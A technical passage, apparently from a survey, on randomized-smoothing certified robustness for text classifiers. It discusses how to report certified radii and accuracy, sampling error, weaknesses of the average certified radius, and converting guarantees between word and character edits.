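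Information about hidden words can still reach the denoiser in a few ways. The denoiser must process each copy separately, because a shared conversation history could reveal a word in one copy that is hidden in another, which would break the proof. Its prompt must not contain the full input or a summary of it. Random choices by the language model do not break the proof if they depend only on the masked text, because identical masked texts then have the same probability of each answer.

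When a defence masks words, the denoiser's prompt can include the number of missing words, because substitutions do not change the text's length. When a defence deletes words, including that number would invalidate the proof, which relies on texts of different lengths producing the same copy. A prompt such as "restore the original 40 words" would make the denoiser's input differ between those texts.

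Developers can test for such leaks by taking two texts that differ in one word, forcing the program to hide that word in both, and using the same random seed. Everything that reaches the language model should then be identical, character for character. Passing the test on some pairs doesn't prove that the program has no leaks, but a single difference means that the masking proof doesn't cover the program.

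## Summarising many radii in one figure

Once the certificates for single texts are sound, somebody still has to condense a few thousand of them into a figure or two. Take ten texts. The classifier gets two wrong, and the other eight have certified radii of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 6 words. Certified accuracy follows by counting:

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
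| Correct texts with at least this radius | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The radii add up to 21, so the average certified radius is 2.1.

### The average is the sum of the curve

As mentioned earlier, the average equals the sum of the certified accuracies at radii 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reason is that a whole-number radius $R$ equals the number of positive whole numbers that don't exceed it:

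$$R=\sum_{r\ge 1}\mathbf{1}[R\ge r].$$

Put this into the definition of the average and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r\ge1}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } R(x_i)\ge r\big]=\sum_{r\ge1}\mathrm{CA}(r).$$

For the ten texts this is $0.7+0.5+0.3+0.2+0.2+0.2=2.1$. The sum starts at radius 1, so it leaves out accuracy on unaltered texts. If the classifier also got the text with radius 0 wrong, the average would still be 2.1.

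Many different curves have the same sum. For example, defence B gets one text wrong and certifies six texts at radius 2 and three at radius 3. Its radii add up to 21, as do those of defence A, described above.

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Defence B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1 |

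Against an attacker who can change two words, B is guaranteed to be right on 90% of the texts and A on 50%. If the attacker can change four, A still has a guarantee for two texts and B has none. The choice between them depends on how many words the attacker can change, which the average does not take into account. *AdaptDel* warns that no single number can summarise certified accuracy without losing critical information, and plots the whole curve next to its averages.

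### Errors and abstentions

Dropping the two misclassified texts, as some papers do, raises the average from 2.1 to $21/8=2.625$. Abstentions can raise it further, because some certification procedures give no answer when the vote is too close. Suppose this happened with the text of radius 0, where the right label won the sample but the lower bound on its vote share was below one half. The procedure of Zeng and colleagues gives such a text a radius of 0 and counts it as correct. A procedure that abstains would lower the accuracy at radius 0 from 80% to 70%. The average over all ten texts stays at 2.1 either way, but the average over correctly answered texts becomes $21/7=3$ with the abstention. Counting errors and abstentions as zeros is safer, since a defence then can't raise its average by abstaining.

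A similar choice arises when the two batches of random copies disagree about the top answer. *CERT-ED* then keeps the first batch's prediction and reports a radius of 0, so its accuracy on unaltered texts includes some predictions that the second batch didn't support. The paper calls this situation unlikely.

Wang and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of inputs whose radius is at least $\delta$, without requiring a correct prediction. Their procedure compares the votes for the correct label with those for every other label, so a wrong answer can't have a positive radius. But at radius 0, the result depends on the radius they assign to errors and abstentions, which the definition doesn't specify. If both are assigned 0, the formula gives 100% for our ten texts instead of 80%.

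### Medians

Zeng and colleagues report the median radius, counting misclassified texts as minus infinity. In their example, five texts have radii of N/A, N/A, 1, 2 and 3, where N/A marks a misclassified text, so the median is 1. Excluding the misclassified texts would raise the median to 2.

They also describe this median as the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. By that definition, defence A has a median of 2, because exactly half of its texts reach that radius. (Software that averages the two middle values would return 1.5.) Defence B also has a median of 2, so A and B have the same two summary figures even though their certified accuracy at radius 2 differs by 40 percentage points.

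The median is the same whether errors rank below zero or count as zero, as long as more than half of the texts are classified correctly. When fewer are, the reported medians differ. Zeng and colleagues give the median as N/A for SST-2 at a masking rate of 90%, where accuracy was 49.6%. *CERT-ED* gives a median of 0 for AG-News at a deletion rate of 99%, where accuracy was 25.05%. A reader who assumes that errors rank below zero would take that 0 to mean that at least half of the news items were classified correctly.

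The median can also fail to separate defences. *AdaptDel* tests smoothed classifiers on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, where they are right less than 60% of the time. More than half of the texts are either misclassified or have a radius of 0, so the median is zero for every method. The mean radius still ranges from 0.61 words for masking to 0.99 for *AdaptDel*.

### Words or a share of the text

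Zeng and colleagues also divide each radius by the length of its text and call the result the certified rate. A text with a larger radius can have a lower rate. For example, a 60-word text with radius 6 has a rate of 10%, while a 12-word text with radius 2 has a rate of 16.7%.

The best median radii are 5 words on AG-News and 2 on SST-2, but the median certified rates are nearly equal, at 11.4% (5 of 44 words) and 10.0% (2 of 20). The rates may be this close because of the suspected off-by-one error, since one word is a larger share of a short text. If each radius were one word smaller, the rates would be 9.1% and 5.0%.

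The rate shows changes that a median in whole words hides. On SST-2, the median radius stays at 1 word at masking rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, while the median rate rises from 5.26% to 5.56% and then 7.41%. Readers can't calculate either unit from the other without the individual texts, so a paper that reports only one should at least publish the lengths.

### Short and long texts

*CERT-ED* divides each test set into quarters by length. For each quarter it gives the median number of different texts that a certificate covers, instead of the radius. One more word of radius multiplies that number by about a million or more, far more than the differences in length within a quarter do, so we can recover the radius. At a deletion rate of 90% the results are:

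| Dataset | Average words, shortest to longest quarter | Median radius in each quarter | Median radius, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 27, 35, 40, 51 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| IMDB | 92, 147, 216, 461 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 74, 172, 282, 396 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 85, 226, 364, 404 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 353, 385, 398, 417 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

On AG-News, the longest quarter of texts has twice the median radius of the shortest. SatNews is a rough control, since its quarters hardly differ in length and have the same median radius. For spam and LUN, the radius is capped at 6 words at this deletion rate, so any further increase would not show. The longest film reviews have the largest median radius, but accuracy on them is slightly lower than on the shortest (87.28% against 88.94%), so longer texts aren't simply easier.

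The average radius over a whole test set depends on the proportions of different kinds of text in it, because their typical radii differ. Suppose one defence has a mean radius of 1 on short texts and 4 on long ones, and a rival has 2 and 5. The rival is better on both. If we test the weaker defence on a set with 80% long texts and the rival on a set with 20%, the averages are 3.4 and 2.6, so the weaker one looks better. If we test both on an even mix, the averages are 2.5 and 3.5.

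Even on a single test set, a higher average may come from one group of texts. AdaptDel+, a variant in *AdaptDel*, tunes the amount of deletion separately for each band of lengths. On IMDB it raises the mean radius from *CERT-ED*'s 2.35 to 2.77, but the median stays at 2. Only the longest quarter of the reviews clearly improves, and results in the other three are mixed, so the higher mean is a poor guide to how well short reviews are protected.

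It is hard to judge a defence by the spread of its radii. Wang and colleagues report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and treat a low value as a sign of stability. *AdaptDel* treats a larger spread as a sign that the method is giving longer texts the larger radii they can support. A defence that certified every text at radius 1 would have no spread, but few people would prefer it for that reason. Results by length group are more useful than either interpretation of the spread.

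### Sampling error over the test set

Zeng and colleagues certify 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset and Wang and colleagues 2,000, while *CERT-ED* uses whole test sets, from 2,378 emails to 25,000 reviews. If $n$ texts are a random sample and a share $\hat p$ of them is correct with a radius of at least $r$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy at $r$ is

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

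If 1,000 texts had the same curve as our ten, certified accuracy would be 80% ± 2.5 points at radius 0, 70% ± 2.8 at radius 1 and 50% ± 3.1 at radius 2. With 25,000 texts, the margin at radius 2 would shrink to 0.6 points. Even accuracy measured on a whole test set has a margin of error if we use it to estimate accuracy on future texts from the same source.

The Clopper-Pearson method used earlier for vote shares also works here, with certified texts in place of votes and a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 500 out of 1,000 it gives 46.9% to 53.1%, the same as the formula. For 5 out of 10 it gives 19% to 81%, so a table as small as ours can't support conclusions. The method is also better than the formula when the certified share is near 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 texts reaches some radius, the formula gives a margin of zero, but Clopper-Pearson gives an upper limit of 0.4%. These intervals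 don't account for the separate chance, at most $\alpha$ per text, that a sampled certificate is wrong.

Small differences in published tables often fall within such margins. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on AG-News of 92.0% at a masking rate of 80% and 92.2% at 85%. The difference is two texts in 1,000, while the margin on each figure is about 1.7 points. Medians are also uncertain. If 52% of 1,000 texts reach radius 5, the median is 5, but the interval for that 52% runs from 48.9% to 55.1%, so the median over all such texts could be 4.

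The margin for the average certified radius is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the radii, counting errors as zeros, divided by $\sqrt n$. For 1,000 texts like our ten, the average is 2.1 ± 0.13. We can also calculate the margin for Wang and colleagues' results, because we can get the standard deviation from their coefficient of variation. The table shows how much their clustering step added to the average radius, leaving aside the faults in the certificates.

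| Dataset | Without clustering | With clustering | Difference | 95% margin, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| AG-News | 3.38 | 3.51 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Only the gain on GSM8K is larger than its margin. But these margins are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if each version had its own sample of texts. If both ran on the same 2,000 texts, most of the random variation from drawing easy or hard texts would cancel out.

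With access to the individual results, a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Suppose two defences run on the same 1,000 texts, and at some radius 60 texts have a certificate only from the first and 30 only from the second. The first leads by 3 points. With $b=60$ and $c=30$, the margin on that lead is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 1.9 \text{ points},$$

so the lead is unlikely to be luck. If we had only the two percentages, both near 50%, the margin would be 4.4 points and we couldn't tell. A file with each text's length, predicted label and radius would let readers make this comparison, and recompute every other summary under whichever convention they prefer.

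## What the average certified radius rewards

A defence can have a clearly higher average certified radius than another and still be the worse choice. Sun and colleagues argue this for randomized smoothing of images and conclude that researchers should stop using the average in that setting. Part of their argument depends on the formula for the radius, which is different for text, so we recompute that part below for deletion and masking.

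Smoothing for images usually adds Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the vote share of the top answer, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for $p$ above one half. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$.

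### A constant classifier can reach any average

Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sampling budget, a classifier that gives every input the same label can exceed any average certified radius. Suppose it always returns the most common of $K$ labels. It is then right on at least one test image in $K$, and its vote is always unanimous. With $N$ unanimous copies, the lower bound on the vote share is $\alpha^{1/N}$, so

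$$\mathrm{ACR}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To exceed an average of $M$, it is enough to take $N>\ln\alpha\,/\ln\Phi(MK/\sigma)$. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, which does not affect the theorem.)

A constant classifier's average certified radius grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies per image. With two labels, $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, an average of 1 takes 301 copies, an average of 2 takes about 218,000, and an average of 3 takes about seven billion. But because the classifier ignores its input, doubling the noise level $\sigma$ doubles the average with no extra copies.

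Noise and budget can also determine the figures reported for a useful classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports median radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 on one dataset, at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each median is the noise level times 1.826, the largest factor that 200 copies allow at $\alpha=0.001$, so the median quadruples only because the noise does.

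Sun and colleagues also give a small example in which the ranking depends on the number of copies. Two labels are equally common and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always predicts the same label, and the other gets every image right with a vote share of 0.9. With 50 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies, the accurate classifier is ahead, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier is ahead again, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead at every larger number. With 100,000 copies, the usual number for images, its average is about 1.91 against 1.26, although it gets half the images wrong.

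### Steep gains near a unanimous vote

The constant classifier wins because the Gaussian radius grows very fast as the vote share approaches 1. Its slope is about $2.5\sigma$ at a vote share of 0.5, $38\sigma$ at 0.99, and more than $1000\sigma$ close to 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising the vote share on one image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average radius as raising it on another from 0 to 0.76, which corrects a wrong answer.

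An image adds nothing to the average certified radius while the correct class has less than half the votes, so a small improvement that leaves it below half doesn't raise the average. Anyone who tunes a training method to raise the average therefore has little reason to work on hard images.

### Raising the average by neglecting hard images

Researchers have relied heavily on the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found 13 papers. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the average, and seven made their claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

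Sun and colleagues tested how much of this progress they could reproduce by neglecting hard images. They made three changes to plain Gaussian training, which trains the base model on noisy images. After a warm-up period, they discarded training images with a low vote share. Among the remaining images, they trained more often on those with larger certified radii. Finally, they searched for noise that caused misclassifications, so that the model could still learn from images it almost always classified correctly.

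The table shows results for $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The last five columns give certified accuracy in percent. CAT-RS has the highest average certified radius of the earlier methods.

| Training | Average radius | At 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.50 | At 1.00 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
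| The three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The three changes give the highest average certified radius, though the lead over CAT-RS is tiny (three repeat runs averaged 0.759). Accuracy at radius 0 is more than nine points lower than with plain training. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, the same approach achieved 85% to 96% of the best earlier methods' gain in average certified radius over plain training.

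Most of the lost accuracy appeared when Sun and colleagues added the search for harmful noise, which mainly affects easy images. When they only discarded images, removing 20% of the training set at this noise level, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4% and the average certified radius was 0.627.

The higher average does reflect some real robustness. At a radius of 1.00, certified accuracy rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, which matters to anyone who expects attacks of that size. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they object that the average hides which inputs do worse as a result. They give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average but never learns to recognise certain faces.

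### The slope for deletion and masking

With two labels, the runner-up gets all the votes that the top answer doesn't, so the deletion formula from Huang and colleagues' *CERT-ED* simplifies. Before rounding down, the radius is

$$r=\frac{\ln(1.5-p)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}},\qquad \frac{dr}{dp}=\frac{1}{(1.5-p)\,(-\ln p_{\text{del}})} .$$

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the factor $1.5-p$ falls from 1 to 0.5, so the slope only doubles. At a deletion rate of 90%, raising the vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.17 words to the radius before rounding, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.76 adds 2.9 words.

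For masking, the formula is almost the same when the text is long, with the masking rate in place of $p_{\text{del}}$. The slope rises less in shorter texts, and it doesn't rise at all if each copy shows only one word. The next table divides the largest possible radius into six equal steps and gives the lower bound on the vote share that each step requires. For deletion and masking, one step is one word. The image column assumes 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$.

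| Step | Gaussian noise on images | Deletion at 90% | Masking, 4 of 40 words visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.9945 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.9993 | 0.910 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.99993 | 0.969 | 0.993 |

For images, the last step requires less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra vote share, while the first requires almost 24 points. For deletion, the last step requires 5.9 points and the first requires 10. Once a text reaches a vote share of 0.969, a higher share does not increase its certified radius, so there is no further incentive to perfect the easiest examples.

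Hard texts still add nothing to the average until their vote share crosses a threshold. At a deletion rate of 90%, raising the correct label's vote share from 0.10 to 0.55 corrects a wrong answer without changing the average. With more than two labels, a certificate that also bounds the runner-up's share makes the threshold somewhat easier for hard texts to reach, since it doesn't always need a majority.

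The small example with two classifiers also gives a better result for text. At a deletion rate of 90% and $\alpha=0.001$, both classifiers average 2 words with 50 copies. With 100 or 200 copies, the classifier that gets everything right averages 3 words and the constant classifier averages 2.5. With several thousand copies, the averages are 4 and 3. The ranking can still depend on the budget when the budget is very small, since with only 20 copies the constant classifier would lead by 1 word to 0.

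### Constant classifiers and published text defences

For text, a fixed deletion rate caps the radius, so a constant classifier can get an arbitrarily large average only by raising that rate, not through a bigger budget alone. If two labels are equally common, the constant classifier gets the maximum radius on half of the texts and zero on the rest, so its average is 3 words at a deletion rate of 90%, 6.5 at 95%, 34 at 99% and more than 100 at 99.66%.

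Masking has a tighter limit because the limit depends on the length of the text. If each copy shows one word of a 40-word text, the attacker must change 20 words to affect half of the copies, so the largest radius is 19 and the constant classifier averages 9.5. As long as at least one word stays visible, the constant classifier's average on balanced two-label data is below a quarter of the average text length. That average is still large on long texts. For example, it is 33.5 words for 231-word reviews with two visible words per copy.

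A classifier that labels every text correctly can therefore have a lower average certified radius than one that ignores the text. With two equally common labels and either deletion or masking of long texts, this happens when the first classifier's vote share on each text is below about 0.79. For images with 100,000 copies, the threshold is about 0.97.

Published defences fall on the wrong side of this comparison. The most common of two labels covers at least half of any test set, so at a deletion rate of 90% a constant classifier averages at least 3 words on the film reviews of IMDB. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues report averages of 2.33 for masking and 2.35 for *CERT-ED* on these reviews, both at 90%, and 2.86 for their own length-dependent method. All three classify at least 86% of the reviews correctly. (The table with these results appears to have two dataset names in the wrong place,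 but the accuracies identify the reviews.)

The same study reports results on Yelp reviews, which have five possible ratings, as the minimum deletion rate of the length-dependent method rises. We calculated the last column for a constant classifier, which is right on at least a fifth of the texts.

| Minimum deletion rate | Accuracy | Average radius | Constant classifier, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
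| 60% | 66.84% | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 65.33% | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 63.13% | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 56.98% | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 48.40% | 1.41 | 2.6 |

From the first row to the last, the average certified radius more than quadruples while accuracy falls by 18 points. At 90% and above, a classifier that gives every review the same rating would have a higher average than the trained one. On spam emails, by contrast, *CERT-ED* reports an average of 5.03 words out of a possible 6. A constant classifier could match that only if at least 84% of the emails had the same label.

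Heavy deletion can push a classifier towards ignoring its input. At a deletion rate of 99%, the *CERT-ED* classifier could only guess on AG-News. For an item of average length, the empty copies alone guarantee a radius of about 18 words. Only a quarter of the answers are right, so the average over the whole test set is at least about 4.5 words. At a rate of 90%, the classifier is far more accurate, but its median radius is 3 words and its maximum is 6. The average certified radius could therefore easily favour the classifier that guesses, although its accuracy on unaltered texts would reveal the problem.

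The median certified radius avoids the mistake here because it is 0 at a deletion rate of 99%, but it can fail on two-label data. If we define the median as the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%, a constant classifier that returns the more common label has the largest median that the deletion rate allows.

Readers can check for this problem by multiplying the share of the most common label by the largest possible radius, which gives the constant classifier's average. A published average below that figure is not by itself evidence of a useful defence.

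### Certified accuracy with the best setting at each radius

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the average certified radius with certified accuracy at each radius, using whichever noise level is best for that radius. This suits someone who first decides how large an attack to withstand and then builds the best model for it. It also avoids penalising a method for a poor choice of noise level.

The resulting curve can describe a system that nobody can build. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one base classifier at three noise levels, along with a row for the best level, which is taken from those three. They also test a system that chooses the noise level separately for each image, and they certify that choice as well.

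| Noise level | At 0 | At 0.50 | At 1.00 | At 1.50 | At 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
| Best level at each radius | 86.61 | 57.02 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 4.89 |
| Chosen for each image | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |

The system that chooses a level for each image is a single working defence, and its certified accuracy is lower than the best-level row at every radius. Fine-tuning the base classifier closes part of the gap, giving certified accuracy of 70.53% at radius 0 and 45.27% at radius 0.50. Someone who doesn't know the size of the attack in advance should look at the curve for one fixed setting.

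For text, the deletion or masking rate takes the place of the noise level. The proposal requires more computation, since certifying a test set at seven deletion rates takes seven times as many runs of the base model as certifying it at one. Picking the best rate on the test texts also makes the results look slightly too good, so researchers should choose it on separate validation texts.

### The distribution of vote shares

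When budgets differ, Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares instead. For every value $p$ from 0.5 to 1, it gives the fraction of test inputs whose correct label has a vote share of at least $p$. They estimate it from 100,000 copies per image. If one model's fraction is higher at every $p$, that model is better at any budget.

A reader can use the distribution to work out the expected certified accuracy for another budget without running the model again. Sun and colleagues give an example for their model with a radius of 0.5, $\sigma=1$, 100 copies and $\alpha=0.01$. An image then needs a vote share of about 0.81. In the distribution, 31.6% of the images reach that share, which is the expected certified accuracy.

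This would be useful for text, where rounding down hides a lot of detail. At a deletion rate of 90%, vote shares of 0.85 and 0.90 both give a radius of 4 words, but the text with 0.90 is close to the next threshold. For two labels, anyone with the distribution could also recompute a *CERT-ED* curve for a stricter failure probability. Recovering the distribution from an old curve works well for images but poorly for text, because a text curve gives only six points at this deletion rate.

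The distribution also has its limits:

- A vote share of 0.9 certifies 2 words at a deletion rate of 80% and 9 words at 95%, so distributions at different rates are not comparable.
- With more than two labels, the runner-up's vote share matters as well.
- For masking and for length-dependent deletion, the required vote share depends on the length of the text, so the distribution has to come with the lengths.
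- Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds involve no vote, so a distribution of vote shares cannot include them.

The estimates also have to be fairly precise. Text papers often use about 4,000 copies, which leaves a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points on a vote share near 0.9. Two distributions can also cross. At $\sigma=0.5$, Sun and colleagues' own model has the highest average of the seven they compare, but it is the worst of them at vote shares below 0.75. The distribution shows this, but the user still has to decide which region matters.

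### The case for keeping an average

We know of no published rebuttal to Sun and colleagues, but later papers differ in what they report. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the same four researchers, reports its main results as certified accuracy at each radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the average certified radius as a main measure and analyses how it falls when fewer copies are available. *RRISE* (2026) reports both the distribution of certified radii and averages.

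One reason to keep an average is that researchers often have to choose a single setting. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) fixes one noise level for each method by maximising the area under its certified accuracy curve, then compares the methods radius by radius. Here the average only selects the setting, and readers still see the curve. (The same paper uses the abbreviation "ACR" for certified accuracy at a given radius, so a figure labelled ACR is not always an average radius.)

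For text at a fixed deletion rate, dividing the average certified radius by the largest possible radius gives the mean certified accuracy over all radii from 1 to that maximum, because the average is the sum of the certified accuracy curve. For *CERT-ED* on IMDB, this is $2.35/6$, or 39%. It is the expected certified accuracy against an attacker whose edit limit is equally likely to be any whole number from one to six.

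Few attackers are like that, and raising the deletion rate to 99% would spread the same weight over limits of up to 68 edits. A better average stops at the largest number of edits, $m$, that the defender wants to withstand:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}\mathrm{CA}(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(R(x_i),m\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

With $m=2$ and two equally common labels, a constant classifier scores 1.0 at deletion rates of both 80% and 99%. A classifier that certifies 90% of the texts at two edits scores at least 1.8. The defender has to choose $m$ before seeing the results because, if the two defences' curves cross, a later choice could favour either one.

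## Comparing radii that count different kinds of change

A guarantee for a set of texts is also a guarantee for every smaller set inside it, but it implies nothing about a larger set. This containment rule is often enough to compare two radii that count different things. Let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be perturbation sets around a text $x$, with $A(x)$ inside $B(x)$. The proof takes two lines:

- If $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$, this includes every $x'$ in $A(x)$.
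- If a text $z$ is in $B(x)$ but not in $A(x)$, a classifier that changes its answer only on $z$ has the guarantee for $A(x)$ but not the one for $B(x)$.

To apply the rule to radii, we need to know the largest number of changes of one kind that a single change of another kind can cause. If one character edit never causes more than $c$ word edits, then $k$ character edits cause at most $ck$ word edits, so a radius of $r$ word edits gives a radius of at least $\lfloor r/c\rfloor$ character edits. If there is no such limit, the converted radius is 0.

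| A certified radius of $r$ | gives a radius of at least | because |
|---|---|---|
| word edits | $r$ word substitutions | every substitution is one edit |
| word edits | $\lfloor r/2\rfloor$ moved words | moving a word takes a deletion and an insertion |
| word edits | $\lfloor r/2\rfloor$ character edits | one character edit causes at most two word edits |
| word substitutions | 0 word edits | an insertion changes the length |
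| word substitutions | 0 character edits | a new space splits a word |
| character edits | 0 word edits | a new word can have any number of characters |

Certified accuracy converts in the same way, and the failure probability stays the same. If the model is correct on 60% of the texts with a radius of at least 4 word edits, it is correct on at least 60% with a radius of at least 2 character edits.

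Sometimes neither set of changes contains the other. Jia and colleagues' synonym certificates let every word of a review change at once, which exceeds a radius of two or three words. But a radius of one arbitrary word includes replacing "good" with "terrible", which no sensible synonym table allows. The rule therefore can't be used to rank their 74.2% on film reviews against a certified accuracy for word edits.

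### Word edits against word substitutions

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues ran their deletion method and Zeng and colleagues' masking method on the same five datasets, with the same kind of base model and the same sampling budget. The table gives the median certified radius for masking, in substitutions, and then for deletion, in word edits.

| Dataset | Rate of 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
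| AG-News | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| IMDB | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Spam-assassin | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 11 / 10 |
| LUN | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 |
| SatNews | 2 / 2 | 4 / 5 | 7 / 8 |

On SatNews at 95%, the deletion classifier's median edit radius of 8 implies a median substitution radius of at least 8, compared with 7 for masking. The deletion classifier therefore has the larger median even against an attacker who can only substitute words, and its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions. If the rerun of masking kept the factor $\beta$, the 7 is too high, which strengthens the conclusion.

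Deletion also has the better median guarantee in the nine of fifteen cells where the two medians are equal, because the same radius covers more texts. Several of these ties are at the largest radius the rate allows, so they show little about the base models. The two certified accuracy curves may still cross at other radii, so the medians alone don't establish which defence is better across all radii.

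The rule doesn't determine which defence is better in the three cells where masking has the larger number. On AG-News at 90%, masking guarantees robustness to 4 substitutions for the median item, and deletion guarantees robustness to 3 edits. If the attacker can only substitute words, masking has the larger proven radius, since *CERT-ED*'s formula gives no more than 3 for substitutions alone. If the attacker can insert even one word, masking has no guarantee, while deletion still has a radius of 3. The choice therefore depends on which edits the attacker can make, and averaging the two cases would hide this.

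A large substitution radius does not guarantee an edit radius above zero. For example, a classifier that answers "positive" when the number of words is even and "negative" when it is odd gives the same label to all texts of the same length. Its substitution radius is therefore as large as it can be, but inserting one word changes its answer.

Padding every text to a fixed length lets a substitution certificate cover only some insertions. An insertion then changes every position from the insertion point through the first empty one. If the certificate also treats the padding as words, a substitution radius of 4 covers an insertion with at most three words after it. An attacker can usually exceed that radius by inserting the word at the front of the text.

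### What a narrower attacker is worth

When the attacker has fewer operations, the perturbation set shrinks and the radius can only stay the same or grow. Huang and colleagues prove a condition for any given mixture of operations, from which we can work out how much it grows. Let $L$ be the lead of the top answer over the runner-up in vote share, and write $p$ for the deletion rate. Suppose it takes $n_{\text{del}}$ deletions, $n_{\text{ins}}$ insertions and $n_{\text{sub}}$ substitutions to turn another text into the certified one. The two texts get the same label if

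$$p^{\,n_{\text{del}}-n_{\text{ins}}}\big(L-1+p^{\,n_{\text{sub}}+n_{\text{ins}}}\big) > 1-p^{\,n_{\text{sub}}+n_{\text{del}}} .$$

With a deletion rate of 90% and vote shares of 0.90 and 0.10, as in the earlier example, the radius for arbitrary edits is 4. If the other text can differ from the certified text only by having extra words, the radius is 5. If it can differ only by lacking some of the certified text's words, the radius is 15.

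The last case is much easier because every copy of the shorter text is also a possible copy of the longer one. This case applies when a deployed classifier receives a text to which someone may have added words. When researchers instead certify unaltered test texts, the attacked version is the longer one, and the radius against insertions is 5. A paper that reports a radius for insertions therefore has to say which of the two texts it certifies.

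### Character edits against word edits

If we split a text into words at its spaces, a single character edit can do one of three things:

- Changing a letter inside a word replaces that word, which is one word edit.
- Putting a space inside a word, as in "go od", replaces one word with two. This takes a substitution and an insertion.
- Removing the space between two words, as in "wasgood", replaces two words with one. This takes a substitution and a deletion.

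Replacing a letter with a space, or a space with a letter, has the same effect as splitting or joining words. Removing a one-letter word such as "a" is one word deletion. One character edit therefore causes at most two word edits, so a word-edit radius of 2 covers any single character edit. Two character edits can split two different words, so covering every pair of character edits takes a word-edit radius of 4.

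This conversion understates the guarantee. A radius of 2 has to cover two substitutions, which are harder to certify against than the one substitution and one insertion or deletion that adding or removing a space can cause. At a deletion rate of 80%, two arbitrary word edits require a lead of 0.72. By the condition above, splitting a word requires a lead of 0.65 and joining two words requires 0.52. Anyone with the vote shares could therefore certify some texts against single character edits even when their word radius is only 1.

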